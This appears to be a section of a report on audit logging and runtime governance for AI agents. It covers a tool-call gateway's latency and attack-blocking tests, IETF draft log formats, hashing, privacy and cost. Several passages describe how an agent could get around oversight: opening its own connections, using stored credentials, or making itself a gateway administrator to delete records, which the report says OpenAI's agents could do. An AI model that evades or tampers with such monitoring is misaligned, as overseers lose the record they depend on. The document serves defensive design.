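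Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that some of them built. It intercepts tool calls before they run, then allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay. In a session with 200 tool calls, it would add less than two seconds.

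If the gateway checked every file that a program opened, the same delay would add about seven minutes to a software build that opens 50,000 files one after another. Operators can therefore send tool calls through a gateway like this, but probably not every file operation that a tool call sets off. As a result, the gateway's record, like the transcript, may miss a file that a script reads without printing anything.

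Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a 200-call session would have two or three false alarms. A gateway that only records requests would avoid these interruptions. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that others should repeat the tests.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports a much smaller figure, single-digit microseconds, but this covers only the policy engine's decision. It does not show that a full gateway can be a thousand times faster than Aegis.

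#### Keeping the agent from going around the gateway

A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent can open its own internet connection or use a password stored on the machine, it can act without leaving an entry in the gateway's log. To prevent this, the operator can block direct connections and store the credentials for outside services only in the gateway. A request that bypassed the gateway would then either fail to leave the machine or arrive without a valid credential.

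The gateway also needs protection from the agent. An agent that made itself an administrator of the gateway, as OpenAI's agents could on the package server, could delete the gateway's records. The gateway should therefore send each entry to a separate system, where it can add entries but not edit or delete them.

The operator must also decide what happens when the gateway breaks down. Cursor's hooks let the agent continue by default, which can leave gaps in the log. The five-plane architecture instead stops any action that the relevant controls have not approved. If a gateway designed that way were unavailable 0.1% of the time, agents would be idle for about nine hours a year. That downtime is worth accepting for an agent that handles customer records, because the operator knows that no action went ahead while the gateway was down.

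Zhao and colleagues recommend assigning a second system, such as a gateway, to log each class of consequential action, and regularly comparing its records with the agent's. This can meet the condition in their coverage proof if no relevant action can bypass the gateway. But if the operator also runs the gateway, a counterparty cannot treat the gateway's records as independent.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz partly address this with a transparency log, an append-only list run by another party. The operator submits a signed record, or only its hash, and gets a receipt. After that, the operator can't deny that the record existed or replace it without detection. The receipt does not prove that the operator submitted every record.

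### What the technical drafts require

Several documents propose what agent logs should contain. Three are drafts published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so publication does not mean the IETF endorses it. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them.

The AI Identity Management System draft is the furthest along. An IETF working group adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with this draft by September 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format, but it is an individual draft without a working group. Its current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The design by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, since revised as *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is also an individual draft. AWS's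 guidance is advice to its customers.

The details for the first two drafts in this table come from the July and March 2026 texts.

| Document | Main fields | Retention period | Does it cover reads? | Does it cover the counterparty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System | Agent, user, resource or tool, action and decision, time and correlation identifier, risk state, withdrawn permissions | Left to each deployment | Yes, where a read needs authorization, but not always the file's name | Partly, if its service takes part |
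| Agent Audit Trail | Eleven, including agent, session, time, action, outcome and the previous entry's hash | 12 months for high-risk systems, 6 months for others | Yes, but with the request's details as a hash | No |
| AWS's guidance | Time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, reason and outcome | 7 days to 7 years, by purpose | Yes, but the listed fields do not include the file | No |
| Auditing architecture | Trace, previous event, actor, user and authorization | Left to later guidance | Yes, at the service | Yes |

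An operator could follow most of these documents and still not know which file an agent opened. Zhao and colleagues found that the AI Identity Management System draft requires the log to record the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. The draft's resource field could hold the name of a storage service instead of a file. An entry with AWS's suggested fields could record a successful read without identifying what the agent read. Adding a required field for the object's unique ID would fix this.

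AWS also describes CloudTrail as a complement that captures agents' actions, but CloudTrail records reads of stored files only if the customer has turned on data events.

In Agent Audit Trail, the agent writes the log, so the hash chain and optional signatures protect the integrity of recorded entries but don't ensure that the agent records every action. The March version also cites Article 12 of the AI Act for the six-month minimum retention period, which is in Articles 19 and 26(6).

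The auditing architecture is the only one of the four that clearly gives the counterparty a role in keeping records. Each service records the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported. The paper acknowledges that this does not help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude. For investigators, it is the most promising design but also among the least developed, because the paper leaves the exact formats and retention rules to future documents.

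Another draft, AGTP-LOG, published through the IETF (2026), addresses a narrower problem. It describes a log of when platforms create, change or revoke an agent's identity. The platform, instead of the agent, signs the entries. An investigator could use the log to check whether an identifier was valid on a given day, but not to find out what the agent read.

### Storing hashes instead of content

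Sharif's format prohibits storing raw inputs and outputs, so the log keeps only hashes of each tool call's parameters and response. This keeps contract terms out of the log but limits what an investigator can learn from it.

Hashes work well for testing a specific suspicion. If the investigator suspects the agent opened the contract, they can reconstruct the request, hash it and look for a match in the log. With a list of 50,000 files, a computer could test every name in under a second. But if the tool added a page number or a time to the request, the investigator would have to reproduce that too, since any difference changes the whole hash.

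A hash of the tool's response can show which version of a file the agent received. If the file has changed since then, an investigator can hash the versions in the backups and look for a match. This fails if the agent read only part of the file or if the tool added line numbers.

Hashes are much less useful when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. An agent's database query could take countless forms, so nobody can recover it from its hash. The log would show that the agent ran a query and perhaps how much data came back, but not whose records it requested.

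Plain hashes protect privacy less than they appear to. A six-digit employee number has only a million possible values, so anyone who obtains the log can hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, so only someone with the key can test guesses. The company has to store the key separately from the log and keep it for as long as it keeps the log.

For most business agents, a sensible compromise is to store the file's internal ID, the agent, the user, the time and the size of the response in readable form, along with a keyed hash of the content. An investigator could then list the files an agent opened without the log holding a second copy of them. The investigator still could not tell which facts the agent took from a file that has since changed, unless a backup survives.

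### Privacy and surveillance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. A log of every file read contains personal data about the people who opened the files and may reveal something about the people the files describe. For example, a file name such as "sick leave" beside an employee's name is sensitive even if the log omits the file's contents.

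Nian and colleagues reply that companies can record selectively, redact or encrypt entries, and store hashes, but acknowledge that they have not shown which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit. AWS recommends removing personal data before writing the log, because otherwise anyone who opens the log can see it. If doing so removes the customer's name from a file path, the entry may no longer identify the file, which is another reason to record an internal ID.

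A read log can also protect the people whose data a company holds, since it shows whom to warn after a leak. This is a better reason to keep a short record of each access than to keep complete transcripts for years.

People may also have a right to have their data erased. Sharif's format replaces an erased entry with a marker that keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes its check. Someone could try to hide an action by labelling its deletion as a privacy request, but the marker would still show that an entry had existed, what type of action it recorded and when someone deleted it. AWS recommends storage that prevents changes, which avoids this misuse but makes legitimate erasure difficult until the retention period ends.

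Employees have a separate reason to object, because an agent's log shows when they were working and what they asked for, and a manager could use it to judge their performance. Giving the agent its own credentials helps, because the company can then log the agent's reads in detail without doing the same for the employee's. The company could also restrict the log to a security team, require a recorded reason for each search and ban its use in performance reviews. These rules only reduce the risk if the company follows them, so the log should also record who searches it.

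If an agent sends the same correlation identifier to a mail provider, a storage provider and a currency service, those companies could combine their records to follow the user's work. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service. The operator would keep the list that connects them, so an outside investigator would need the operator's cooperation to join the logs.

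### Theft, cost and unread logs

A central log is a valuable target. Transcripts can contain passwords, and a thief can use even a bare list of file names to work out where to look. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or hash of each access token instead of the token itself, so that nobody can sign in with a stolen log. Storing less content and deleting it sooner also limit the damage. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to put everything in one place, but a much weaker reason not to keep a short access record.

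Storage costs are unlikely to stop small services from logging. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 GB in a year before compression, which would cost less than 20 cents a month at the storage price used above. The time needed to secure the log and answer requests about it is a larger burden, and a single developer running a free currency converter may reasonably refuse it. In that case, the operator's gateway is the better place for the record, because the company that wants the evidence pays for it.

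Many companies also collect logs that they rarely analyse. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that this was true of Microsoft's email access log. An unread log doesn't shorten the detection delay, but it can help once someone suspects an incident, if the company still has it and someone knows how to search it. AWS recommends preparing common searches in advance.

Software can also do much of the routine log review. If both the gateway and the agent record a correlation identifier for each request, a program can compare the two logs every night and report only the entries without a match. With 10,000 requests a day and a mismatch rate of 0.1%, a person would have ten entries to check each morning.
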